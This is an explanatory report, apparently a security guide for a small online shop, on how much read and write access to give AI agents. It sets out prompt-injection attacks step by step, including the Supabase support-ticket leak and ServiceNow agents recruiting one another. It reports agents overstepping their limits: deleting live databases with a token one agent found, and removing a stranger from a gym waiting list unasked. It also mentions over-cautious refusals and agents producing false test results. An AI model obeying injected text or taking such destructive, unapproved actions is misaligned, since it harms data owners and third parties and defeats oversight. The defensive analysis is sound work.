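Ocean can combine the restricted path with SQL on open tables. If an employee asks which projects they share with the colleagues they have to review, Ocean can get the colleagues' identifiers through the restricted path, then use them in SQL on the open project tables. This takes more calls than a single query did.

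When the team repeated the original test, the feedback and scores never reached the model, so no wording of the question could have extracted them. For a while, though, Ocean became too cautious. When asked to show "all reviews in the company happening now", it replied that it had no tool for that. The team fixed this without changing the access rules, by explaining in the prompt that "all" means all the rows the user is allowed to see.

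Fourteen automated tests now send difficult requests to the real model. One puts a secret in the settings table and asks Ocean to print everything there. The test fails if the secret appears in the answer or if Ocean even attempts the SQL query. The weakest part of the design is probably the parser, which follows PostgreSQL's grammar although the database is SQLite. A query that the parser and SQLite parse differently might get past the check, so the team allows only a tested subset of SQL that both support.

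### A support ticket that exposed a private table

An outsider can also choose what an agent reads. In 2025, a team called General Analysis demonstrated this with the MCP server of Supabase, the PostgreSQL hosting company. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, explains the attack, which targets a developer using the agent in Cursor, a code editor:

1. The attacker files a support ticket that contains instructions for the agent.
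2. The developer asks the agent to list the latest tickets, and the attacker's text enters the prompt.
3. The agent follows the instructions and reads `integration_tokens`, a private table. Its database account is exempt from row-level security, so the database allows this.
4. The agent adds the contents of the table to the ticket as a new message.
5. The attacker opens the ticket and reads them.

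The agent never contacts an outside address. The company's own ticket page delivers the data, so an outbound proxy would have had nothing to block.

A read-only setting would have stopped this version of the attack at the fourth step, but only after the third step had put the tokens in the prompt and sent them to the model provider. If the agent also had a web tool, the attacker could have told it to send the tokens out through that tool. Willison accepts that read-only access removes one part of the lethal trifecta here, but still sees "enormous risk" in connecting such an agent to a database. An account without permission to read the token table would have stopped the attack at the third step, whatever other tools the agent had.

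Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. The company also objected that its server does not bypass row-level security. Row-level security does not restrict an exempt account, however, and Supabase conceded that the account in the demonstration had higher privileges. McKerchar confirms that the best-known attacks of this type are still mostly demonstrations, but cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

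Supabase's server now wraps query results in a warning not to follow any instructions inside them. The company tested this on weaker models, which are easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it. Its main advice is therefore to keep agents away from production data, and to use read-only mode if a business must connect one to real data. Developers can follow this advice by working on a copy with invented customers, but the shop's support agent needs the real cases.

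Customers still have to make sure that read-only mode is set. Supabase recommends it and includes it in the addresses its dashboard generates, but not in the plain address in its setup instructions. In September 2025, the company promised access tokens with narrower permissions, but in its current documentation it still instructs customers who register their own login application to grant it write access to every available scope. Those customers can have a read-only connection that uses a credential with full write access.

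### Credentials in readable data

Attackers have good reason to look for tokens, because a token for another system may allow writes there even if the agent's database account is read-only. At the software company PocketOS, an agent deleted production data with a token it had found in a file.

Credentials turn up in configuration files, logs, old scripts and chat messages. Supabase's read-only mode switches off eleven tools that make changes, but the agent can still fetch service logs and the source code of a customer's functions. Developers sometimes leave keys in both.

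An agent can use a stolen key only if it has a tool that can send arbitrary requests, such as a command line or a general web tool. The shop's agent has no such tool, provided its courier tool accepts only a parcel number. But it could still include the key in a reply, and whoever received the reply could use the key.

The best protection is to keep keys out of everything the agent can read. OpenAI also recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for one task and one system. They help most when the leak is slow, such as when an attacker must wait for a support reply. An automated attack could use a fresh key within seconds. OpenAI adds that after an incident, a company has to deal with existing tokens, since they may keep working after it stops issuing new ones.

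As a further check, McKerchar suggests scanning outgoing network traffic for text that looks like a key and raising an alarm when a known key goes to an unfamiliar service. The scanner has to decrypt the traffic first. It would catch a careless agent that pasted a key into a web request, but not one that leaked the key a letter at a time.

### Queries that slow the database

A read-only agent can also disrupt a system by asking too much of it. Ocean's tool returns at most 500 rows, but a row limit doesn't limit the work behind the answer. Suppose the shop has 10,000 customers and an agent writes this query by mistake:

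```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM customers a, customers b, customers c;
```

The query counts the possible combinations of three customers. It returns a single row, but the database has to count 10,000³ combinations, or one trillion. At ten million a second, that takes about 28 hours. If the agent's harness times out and resends the query, the database may have to run both.

A time limit on queries is the obvious remedy. Ocean's code sets one at five seconds, but Platonov and Turner report that the team had to leave it off until the maker of a software library released a fix. They accept this for an internal tool but insist on a working limit for anything that serves customers. In PostgreSQL, an agent that writes its own SQL can override the five-second default on its role, so the tool server has to cancel slow queries itself. A read replica also helps, because a heavy query there mostly slows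 the copy while the shop keeps taking orders on the original.

### Access mode and outbound path together

The harm an agent can still do depends on its access mode and whether its outbound path is open. The table applies to an agent that can read private data and receives text from strangers. The outbound path is open if the agent can get data to an outsider by any means, including through a page that outsiders can view.

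| | Outbound path closed | Outbound path open |
|---|---|---|
| **Read-only access** | Employees see data they have no right to see; false answers mislead them; heavy queries slow the database | Outsiders can obtain everything the agent can read, including credentials that allow changes elsewhere |
| **Write access** | The agent can corrupt or delete whatever its account may change, and leave instructions for other agents | All of these harms, plus harmful messages to outsiders in the company's name |

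An agent's settings can put it in the wrong cell. Write access to a ticket that customers can view is an outbound path, so the Supabase demonstration belongs at the bottom right even if a firewall blocks all internet access. An agent at the top right can effectively move down a row by finding a credential for another system. The shop has to check where each permitted change will appear and what each readable file contains.

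If a business can fix only one of the two controls at first, the choice depends on its data. The shop has good backups and sensitive customer records, so it should close the outbound path first. A wholesaler whose agent reads only a public catalogue has nothing to leak, and would gain more from making access read-only.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) defines the properties in its guideline as follows:

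- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of these within a session, the period in which it keeps the same context. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions or the developer must provide another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

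Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam telling it to forward the user's inbox to the attacker. The developer can block the attack by accepting mail only from trusted senders, which keeps out untrusted input. Running the assistant in a test environment without real data removes its access to private information. The developer can also stop it from sending mail freely by allowing only trusted recipients or having a person check each draft.

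Property C is present in all four cells of the table except read-only access with a closed outbound path. The shop's agent already has A and B, so it may run unsupervised only in that cell. The rule also gives the right answer for the Supabase demonstration, which had all three properties. Switching to read-only access would not have satisfied the rule if the agent could still reach the web. But because C covers both changing data and sending it out, the rule does not distinguish a likely theft from a likely deletion, and a business still needs the table to decide which control to add.

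The rule also permits some harmful designs. Ocean would have passed because it answered employees' questions inside the company, yet it still disclosed the reviews. An agent that reads only trusted material may have both B and C, and it can still delete the wrong records. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover mistakes or excessive privileges. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objects to the combination of A and C, which Meta's diagram had marked as safe. For example, an agent with no private data could follow a web page's instructions to submit false reports on other people's sites. The rule works best as a minimum requirement, and Meta calls it a supplement to least privilege.

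Meta also allows an agent to change its combination during a session. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An injected instruction from the web could still be in its context, but the agent couldn't send anything out. The shop could have its agent look up the parcel, close the route to the courier, and only then open the customer's account. An employee would have to check the reply, because sending it would reopen a path out.

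### Permissions that combine across agents

The table and the rule both apply to one agent at a time, so they can miss a theft that requires two agents' combined permissions. Suppose the shop's support agent can read customer records and write case notes, but can't send anything outside. A second agent can't read customer records, but it reads the notes and emails suppliers about lost parcels, using whatever address a note contains. A hostile customer's email could make the support agent copy another customer's record into a note, along with the attacker's address, and the second agent would send the record there.

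AppOmni, a security company, found a similar weakness in the agents in Now Assist, part of ServiceNow's business software. By default, the software grouped agents into teams whose members could discover one another. An instruction hidden in data that one agent read could lead it to recruit another for actions such as copying company data and changing records. This worked even with ServiceNow's protection features on. According to The Hacker News (2025), AppOmni's Aaron Costello said this was "expected behavior" under the default settings, not a bug. AppOmni recommends supervising the agents and keeping their duties separate.

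*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such combinations before deployment. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read. If two agents can message each other directly, it draws arrows in both directions, since a reply can also carry an injection. An agent's effective reach is its own permissions plus those of every agent the arrows lead to, directly or through other agents.

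To keep the diagram manageable, Parisel retains an arrow only if the two agents' permissions lie far enough apart in the company's structure. The distance between two resources is

F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both, and F runs from 1 to 2 with their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, two sensitive resources within finance are about 0.05 apart (1.75 ÷ 32). A finance resource and an engineering resource are about 0.22 apart (1.75 ÷ 8), which Parisel sets as the threshold.

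In the example, the method can find a pair of agents in which one can influence the approval of its own request, even though each permission looks ordinary. The first agent requests the release of a restricted resource and can add to the evidence for the review. The second reads that evidence and decides on the release.

Parisel presents the method as a cautious screen. It assumes that an agent could use every permission of every agent it reaches, which will often be false. A match is therefore a reason to review the design, not proof that an attack would work. The company in the example is invented, and the threshold suits large organisations better than small ones. If the shop's two agents both belong to customer service, the method could drop the arrow between them. With only a handful of agents, the shop can keep every arrow and check each by hand.

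Read-only access helps here because an agent that can't write to a shared record can't start a chain through one. The exception is an agent with memory that lasts between sessions. McKerchar compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that loads every time, and recommends logging each change to memory as a security event. Where agents must share records, the shop can limit the agent that writes to suppliers, like the refund agent, to taking only the order number from a case note.

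## What write access gains and what it has cost

A read-only support agent can find out that a parcel is lost, but an employee still has to issue the refund, correct the case file and answer the customer. With write access, the agent can do all three. Agents have also used write access to delete live databases, in one case within nine seconds.

### Demand for tools that act

Developers increasingly install tools that let agents change things. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers and had a language model sort them into three classes. Fourteen experts each classified 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

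| Class | What the tool does | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reads data, such as search results or database records | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Analyses or plans, as a calculator does | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Changes something outside the agent, such as a file, a mailbox or a bank balance | 36.0% | 64.8% |

In the table, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of monthly downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same study, puts the starting share at 24%. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the growth came from tools that control a web browser or a whole computer.

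Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because they count installations, not the calls an agent makes afterwards. Stein had figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and treated each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server offers two reading tools and eighteen action tools, one installation adds eighteen uses to the action class, even if the agent only reads pages. The data also leave out remote servers and the ready-made connectors in chat assistants, which a small shop would probably use to connect its mail. Stein warns that the numbers may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The downloads are good evidence that developers want agents that can act, but weak evidence of how often agents do so.

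Some of these tools carry high stakes. The number of servers Stein found that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Medical tools were more limited, and might process images, for example, but not authorise prescriptions.

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' traffic and had Claude rate each one. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example.

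That average would be misleading for the online shop. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files many times before anything leaves the company. The shop's agent makes about five calls per case, and the last one sends the reply, so the shop's rate would be about 20%. Claude also had a limited view of the systems behind each call, so it could not tell from a request to delete a database whether the customer had a backup.

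There is less evidence of what businesses gain. Clinton reports that in July 2026 an agent wrote more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff submitted for review. The agent works on temporary machines that hold no production keys, and a person reviews each change. The figure measures volume, not the time or money saved. Anthropic also reports that its internal users' success rate on their hardest coding tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The models improved during those months, so wider access can't account for all of the gains.

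### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that Replit's chief executive responded to the incident. The agent evidently still had permission to delete the database during the freeze. A read-only credential for that period would have blocked the deletion.

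The deletion at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, happened on 24 April 2026. Accounts differ on how the agent got access. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes an agent that had permission to work with production-level access. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, mentions an AWS key. The founder's own post is the best source for this detail. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the deletion happened like this:

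1. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, where the company tests changes.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
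4. Railway did not restrict tokens by purpose, so this one could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database. It also held the backups, because Railway stored them on the same volume.

At first, the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails. A month later, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) still described some recent data as permanently lost. But *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) had reported on 30 April that both Crane and Railway said the data was back. Leib's version is probably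 right, though the recovery came too late to help that Saturday's customers.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is also model output and may not describe the real cause. In it, the agent quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive commands that the user hasn't requested. The rule was about git, but its purpose was clear enough, and it didn't prevent the deletion. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

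A token limited to web domains would have made the request fail, but Railway didn't offer one. PocketOS could instead have kept the token out of files the agent could read, or blocked the agent's connections to Railway if the staging work didn't need them. With a recent backup at another company, PocketOS could have restored most of its data the same day.

In a third case, on 28 July 2026, the agent didn't need to find a credential because it had been given access. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal project and let it repair the database's structure on its own. A Russian news report, *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026), explains the error. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares versions of a database's structure. To make the comparison, Prisma empties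 and rebuilds a separate "shadow" database, but the agent gave it the live database's address instead.

Prisma reset all 22 tables, deleting the site's users, their reviews and nearly 130 of its main entries. Two tables disappeared altogether because Prisma rebuilt the database from an outdated description that didn't include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, partly from backups.

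The name of that command doesn't suggest deletion, so a person might easily have approved it, and a filter that searched commands for words such as "drop" or "delete" would have let it through. If the agent's account had lacked the right to drop tables, the command would have failed regardless of its name. The developer could also have prevented a mix-up between the two databases by giving the agent only the address of a test copy.

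Similar reports keep appearing. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, lost his database while using Claude Code to update a website. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* covers an October 2026 incident in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season of a Swedish television show. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* puts the loss at "hundreds of days" of work. If the agent only needed to read the finished episodes, a read-only mount would have protected them.

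### A stranger's place on a waiting list

An agent can also damage data that belongs to someone else. In August 2026, news outlets reported that an Australian named Andrew had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. *Gym Booking Task Turns Into Real-World AI Cyberattack* (Paganini, 2026) identifies the assistant as OpenClaw running on Claude. The assistant found a way to book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed.

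Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the assistant whether it could move him to the top. In the reply quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the assistant said it had discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and had tested this by removing the person in first place. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the episode Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notes that Andrew hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't reverse it.

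The assistant presumably had only an ordinary member's access, so Andrew had nominally followed the rule of least privilege. But the gym's server allowed that member to cancel anyone's place. An outbound allowlist would not have helped, because the assistant needed the gym's website to do its job. The gym could have prevented the removal by checking that each reservation belonged to the person cancelling it. Andrew could have used a tool limited to listing classes and booking them under the normal rules.

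The online shop is in the gym's position as well as Andrew's, since customers will send their own agents to its order pages. The Australian Signals Directorate warns companies with online services that agents may find and exploit flaws quickly and on a large scale. If the shop's server lets any customer cancel any order, limits on the shop's own agent won't protect the shop.

### How common the incidents are

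No one has a reliable figure for how often AI systems cause harm in business. Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data-security company Cyera, assembled the largest collection of cases from 7,246 public reports dated September 2023 to May 2026. They sorted the reports with Claude Opus 4.7, reviewed the results by hand and kept 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. They say an AI system caused direct harm without an outside attacker in 188 of those cases.

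A vendor selected the 188 incidents, and their details call for caution. Halamish and Tokarev divide them into three categories whose counts add up to 218, and the article doesn't explain the difference. Three incidents each involve a $47,000 bill from an agent stuck in a loop, and these may be versions of the same story. Another incident is a leak of Sears customer records from a publicly accessible database, a serious failure that an ordinary configuration error could have caused without any agent.

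The collection is more useful as a guide to the kinds of damage people report. Of the 137 incidents that Halamish and Tokarev class as real-world damage, 65 (47%) involved deleted data or code. In one case from Amazon's cloud division, an agent fixing a fault reportedly deleted and recreated part of a live system, causing an outage of about 13 hours. Another 23 incidents involved silent failures, such as invented records or false test results. Backups help less with these, because a company may copy the false records every night for weeks before anyone notices.

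Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they connect with the spread of coding agents. Incidents would increase with the number of agents even if each agent were becoming safer, and the collection doesn't count the tasks that went well. Cyera believes that companies don't disclose many of their incidents. This is plausible, and it means the true number could be far higher.

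### How much write access to allow

The Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guidance, written by six national cyber agencies, contains the strictest advice. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to widen access and autonomy in phases, and to be ready to withdraw them after failures. Until security standards mature, they would put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process is necessary, since dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

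Taken literally, the advice rules out the shop's support agent, which reads a customer's address and payments in almost every case. It also sorts tasks by how risky they seem, but the actual risk is hard to judge beforehand. Booking a gym class seems low-risk, yet a stranger lost their place because of one such booking. The permissions an agent has for a task are a better guide to its risk than the task's description.

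Anthropic's advice starts much the same way. Clinton describes the company's default as enabling an agent for a small group, watching what it does and then expanding access. The main difference from the agencies is the end point, because Clinton expects companies to work up to agents that hold their own accounts and run for days. Clinton also advises security teams to look for the conditions under which they would approve a use. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that approval.

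A third view is that write access is acceptable as long as the writes are checked. After losing the database, Crane wanted narrower tokens, backups in a separate place and confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, rather than read-only agents. Antipov likewise blames the July deletion partly on unrestricted access to a live database. Clinton's incident agent had much more limited write access. It couldn't edit or delete anything, and the worst result its designers could think of was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted chat channel. The worst case was more serious with the newer model, but a person still had to review the code fix it requested.

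This third view fits the incidents best. The agents in the July and PocketOS cases had to change something to do their jobs, so read-only access everywhere would have removed the risk but also prevented the work. Neither job required permission to delete live data. The developers could have let the agents write to a test copy and blocked writes to the live data.

Write access depends on checks that work. Anthropic argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, because experienced users supervise differently. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving to monitoring. Monitoring suits work on a test copy, where a mistake stays harmless until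 someone notices it. It would have done little for PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for almost anyone to interrupt it.

Limits that are too tight can create a different risk. Clinton argues that when security teams refuse requests, employees connect agents on their own, leaving the company with no record of what those agents do and usually no way to switch them off. This could easily happen at the shop. An employee's own login can probably edit and close tickets, so an unapproved agent using it would have write access that the official read-only agent lacks.

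Clinton gives no figures for how often this happens. The argument also supports giving staff a convenient approved agent more than giving that agent broad access. At Anthropic, compliance staff who weren't engineers built their own agents on an internal platform, where the company could see the agents. The shop could similarly let its agent save drafts and add case notes, which would give staff much less reason to look for another tool.

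### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation gives an idea of how rare serious incidents have to be. Suppose write access saves an employee eight minutes per task, at $30 an hour. That is $4 per task. If an incident costs $500,000, write access pays on average only when

p < s ÷ L

where p is the chance of an incident per task, s is the saving per task and L is the loss per incident. Here the limit is 4 ÷ 500,000, or 8 incidents per million tasks. All the amounts are invented, but the table shows which of them matter most.

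| Saving per task | Loss per incident | Break-even rate per million tasks | At 10,000 tasks a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $500,000 | 8 | One incident in 12.5 months |
| $4 | $5,000 | 800 | Eight incidents a month |
| $3 | $5,000 | 600 | Six incidents a month |
| $1 | $500,000 | 2 | One incident in 50 months |

In the second row, good recovery cuts the loss to $5,000, and the business can tolerate 100 times as many incidents. The third row assumes that recovery and other safeguards cost $1 per task. That lowers the limit by a quarter, which is small compared with the hundredfold increase.

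The last row corrects a likely mistake in the first. The saving should include only what write access adds over the best agent without it. If an agent that only drafts changes already saves six of the eight minutes, full write access saves only two more, worth $1. The shop would then need incidents to be four times rarer than the first row suggests.

By starting small and watching for incidents, a company can estimate an upper limit on how often they happen. If an agent completes n tasks without an incident, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no incidents in n tasks is about 5%. To show that the rate is below 8 per million, the shop would need 375,000 tasks without an incident, which would take more than three years. To show that the rate is below 800 per million, the shop would need 3,750 such tasks, or about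 11 days' work.

A short pilot can therefore justify write access when mistakes are easy to undo, but it provides very little evidence about mistakes that cost half a million dollars. That evidence also has to be gathered again when the model changes, as the change in Anthropic's incident agent suggests. The shop will benefit more from reducing the cost of incidents than from trying to prove that they are rare.

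The sum treats one loss of $500,000 as equal to a hundred losses of $5,000, although a small shop might survive the smaller losses and go bankrupt after the large one. It also counts only the shop's own costs, but at PocketOS, much of the harm fell on the rental firms and their customers. The person who lost a place at the gym had no part in the decision to use an agent.

It also assumes that incidents occur independently and at a steady rate. But an attacker who finds an email that works will send it again, and a faulty model update can affect every agent that runs on it at once. Months without an incident are poor evidence that neither will happen.

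The $5,000 loss applies only to changes the shop can undo. For payments and outgoing mail, the shop has to reduce the loss in advance, for example by capping the size of each refund.

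## Ways to permit changes within limits

Suppose the shop wants its agent to handle a $40 refund for a lost parcel. The shop can give the agent something between read-only access and permission to pay out any sum. The agent can draft the refund for an employee to pay, or pay it under a cap. The shop can also combine such limits.

### Drafts, previews and copies

With propose-only access, the agent drafts a change and something else carries it out. For example, an agent can use its credential to add rows to a table of proposed refunds, but the payment service rejects that credential. A separate program with its own credential pays each refund after an employee accepts it. Draft emails work the same way if the agent can save them but not send them. Programmers have long used pull requests, which are proposed code changes that stay separate from the main version until someone merges them.

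A draft can have effects before anyone accepts it. Opening a pull request often starts automated tests, which run the proposed code, sometimes with credentials that the agent doesn't have. The shop should keep production keys out of those tests. It should also check who can see drafts, because if a customer can open the ticket page, a draft reply there has in effect already been sent.

A preview shows what a change would do before it happens. If an agent wants to close old cases, the preview might list 312 of them, and an employee who expected about 30 would stop it. After approval, the software should apply the saved list instead of running the search again, and skip any record that someone has edited since the preview. A version number on each record makes this easy:

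```sql
UPDATE cases SET status = 'closed', version = 13
WHERE id = 745 AND version = 12;
```

If an employee has edited case 745 in the meantime, its version is no longer 12 and the command changes nothing. The weak point is the preview, which could itself change data, as the comparison command did when it emptied 22 live tables in July. The safest way to run a preview is from an account without write permission.

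The agent can also have full write access to a copy of the data or a separate branch of the code, where tests run before a person merges the result. This suits programming and changes to a database's structure, but not refunds, because the customer has to receive real money. The merge is then the risky step, because a reviewer will check 2,000 changed rows less carefully than 20, and the original may have changed since the agent copied it. Where possible, the shop should use invented customer records in the copy.

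### Narrow operations and caps

For refunds, the tool server can offer one business operation instead of general SQL. The agent supplies an order number and an amount, and ordinary code does the rest:

```
refund(order_no, amount):
  refuse unless the courier lists the parcel as lost
  refuse unless amount is a finite number above 0
  refuse if amount > price paid, or amount > 50
  refuse if the order already has a refund
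  refuse if today's refunds + amount > 500
  record the refund, then pay the card used for the order
```

The agent can't choose the card, so an injected instruction can't redirect the money to a stranger. Common software for building agents leaves such checks to the developer. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are allowed, so they accept any well-formed account number, even an attacker's.

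Mellafe Zuvic built a checker called ScopeGate that runs between the model and the tools. It refuses unlisted tools, values outside a fixed list and amounts above a ceiling. An early version let through NaN ("not a number"), a special value that programs use for undefined results. Checking whether NaN is above the ceiling always returns false, so the payment passed. The second line of the shop's code prevents this by requiring a finite number.

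The corrected checker stopped all 48 disguised or malformed requests in a fixed test. It also stopped all 29 unauthorised attempts by an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal. The test for wrongly refused requests used only ten legitimate calls, too few to show how often the checker would block real work.

These checks matter more with cheap models, which a shop with 10,000 cases a month would be tempted to use. Mellafe Zuvic reports a sandboxed comparison of 27 models in which those built for low cost attempted the attacker's action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for flagship models.

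Payments need a limit on their total as well as a cap on each one. ScopeGate's published algorithm compares each amount with a ceiling but keeps no running total. With a $50 cap and one refund per second, an agent could pay out $90,000 in half an hour. The daily limit in the shop's code reduces that to $500, provided the code reserves each amount before paying it. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both pass the check. If several agents can issue refunds, they need to share one total. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, names limits on such combined effects as one of the main unsolved problems in the field.

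Narrow operations take work because a developer has to write and maintain one for each task. They can also approve false claims. A customer who received the parcel may still get a refund if the courier's records are wrong, though an employee would probably make the same mistake.

### Expiring credentials and reversible deletion

The shop can issue a credential for a single action. When the agent requests the $40 refund, a separate service checks the request and creates a token that works once, for that order and amount, and expires after a minute. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends such just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions. It also warns about systems that check permissions only at startup, because an attacker can exploit a permission that is no longer valid.

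The weak point is the service that issues the tokens. If it grants whatever the agent requests, an agent hijacked by prompt injection can request a token for the attacker's purpose. The service therefore needs the same checks as the refund code, and the agent must not be able to change those checks.

A business can make deletion reversible by having the agent mark records as deleted instead of removing them. The mark hides a record from the shop's pages, and a separate job removes the record after perhaps 30 days. In PostgreSQL, the administrator can let the agent's role update only the column that holds the mark. The agent could still hide every record in the table, so this needs a cap too, but one command would restore them all.

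Backups protect against other kinds of damage, unless the agent can reach them, as it could at PocketOS. The shop should store them in a different account, behind a credential that isn't stored on any agent's machine, and keep them for longer than it takes to notice an error.

### Approval by a person

Products differ in how often they require approval, and *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes four patterns. Users of Claude approved every call to a custom MCP server, with the function and its arguments shown on screen. Users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, approved only risky actions, such as network access. People who linked Gmail or Slack to a chat assistant approved a set of permissions once. Many home-made agents required no approval.

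Frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. In Anthropic's controlled study, 86.4% of testers failed to stop a clearly dangerous command. If a second approver failed equally often and decided independently, the command would still get past both about 75% of the time (0.864²). Support staff who handle refunds may do better or worse than the paid testers.

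Fewer approval prompts should help. If each case takes about five tool calls, approving every call would mean 50,000 decisions a month. At 30 seconds each, that is about 417 hours, and nobody would spend that long on each decision. If the shop required approval only for refunds, and had 300 a month, the work would take two and a half hours.

The Australian Signals Directorate advises that a system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Its examples of such actions are system resets, outbound connections and the deletion of critical records. For actions with moderate stakes, it suggests having several agents approve them. That seems a weak check if the agents run on the same model and read the same email, since the same injected text may fool all of them.

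An approver who sees only "Allow the refund tool?" has nothing to judge. For the lost parcel, the screen could show this:

| What the employee sees | Where the software gets it | What it helps to catch |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay $40 to the card used for order 1182" | The stored request that will run after approval | A wrong amount or recipient |
| "Parcel lost on 1 December; no earlier refund" | The courier and the order database | A false claim in the email |
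| "Requested in a customer's email" | The harness's log | An instruction that no employee gave |
| "This payment cannot be reversed" | A fixed text for the operation | A serious action that looks routine |

The model should not write any of the text on the approval screen, because a hijacked agent could write a convincing reason for a bad refund. The approval should apply only to the values shown, so that any change to the amount requires a new decision.

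The shop can test whether its approvals work by occasionally adding a bad request for an invented customer and counting how many employees refuse it. If most accept it, the approval step mainly adds delay, and the shop should rely on its caps.

### Separating the reader from the actor

An agent that reads strangers' emails is easier to hijack than one that never sees them. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries and delegations that expire. The shop could divide the refund like this:

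1. The reader receives the customer's email. It has no tools that change or send anything, and it fills in a form with an order number and one of five request types.
2. Ordinary code checks the form.
3. The actor receives the form but not the email. It looks up the order and calls the refund operation.

The handover is safe only if the form cannot carry instructions. The code in the second step should reject free text, unknown request types and anything that doesn't look like an order number. It should also use the customer's login to confirm that the order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket, since anyone can forge a sender's address. The actor should get the reason for the refund from the courier's records and ignore any reason given in the email.

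An injected instruction can still make the reader fill in a valid but wrong form, such as a cancellation instead of a refund, but the attacker can affect only their own order, and only in one of five ways. The task is so regular that the actor may not need a model. Replying to the customer is harder, because whoever drafts the reply needs the email's text. A third agent with no access to refunds can draft it, and an employee can send it.

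Another approach is to fix the plan before the agent reads anything from outside. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a planner that lists the steps and an executor that gets only the tool for the current step. Injected text can't add a step, but it can corrupt the data passed between steps. In the paper's example, the agent summarises a report from a hostile website and emails the chief executive a summary that includes the attacker's text. A fixed plan also fails when an email the agent reads reveals the need for a step that isn't in the plan, and a new plan made after reading that email is exposed to any text injected in it.

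The programming harness in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sets a ceiling on the agent's permissions instead of fixing a full plan. A model predicts from the task which permissions it will need, and the harness fixes the ceiling before any text from the code repository reaches the model. If the agent delegates work to another agent, the second agent's permissions must stay under the same ceiling.

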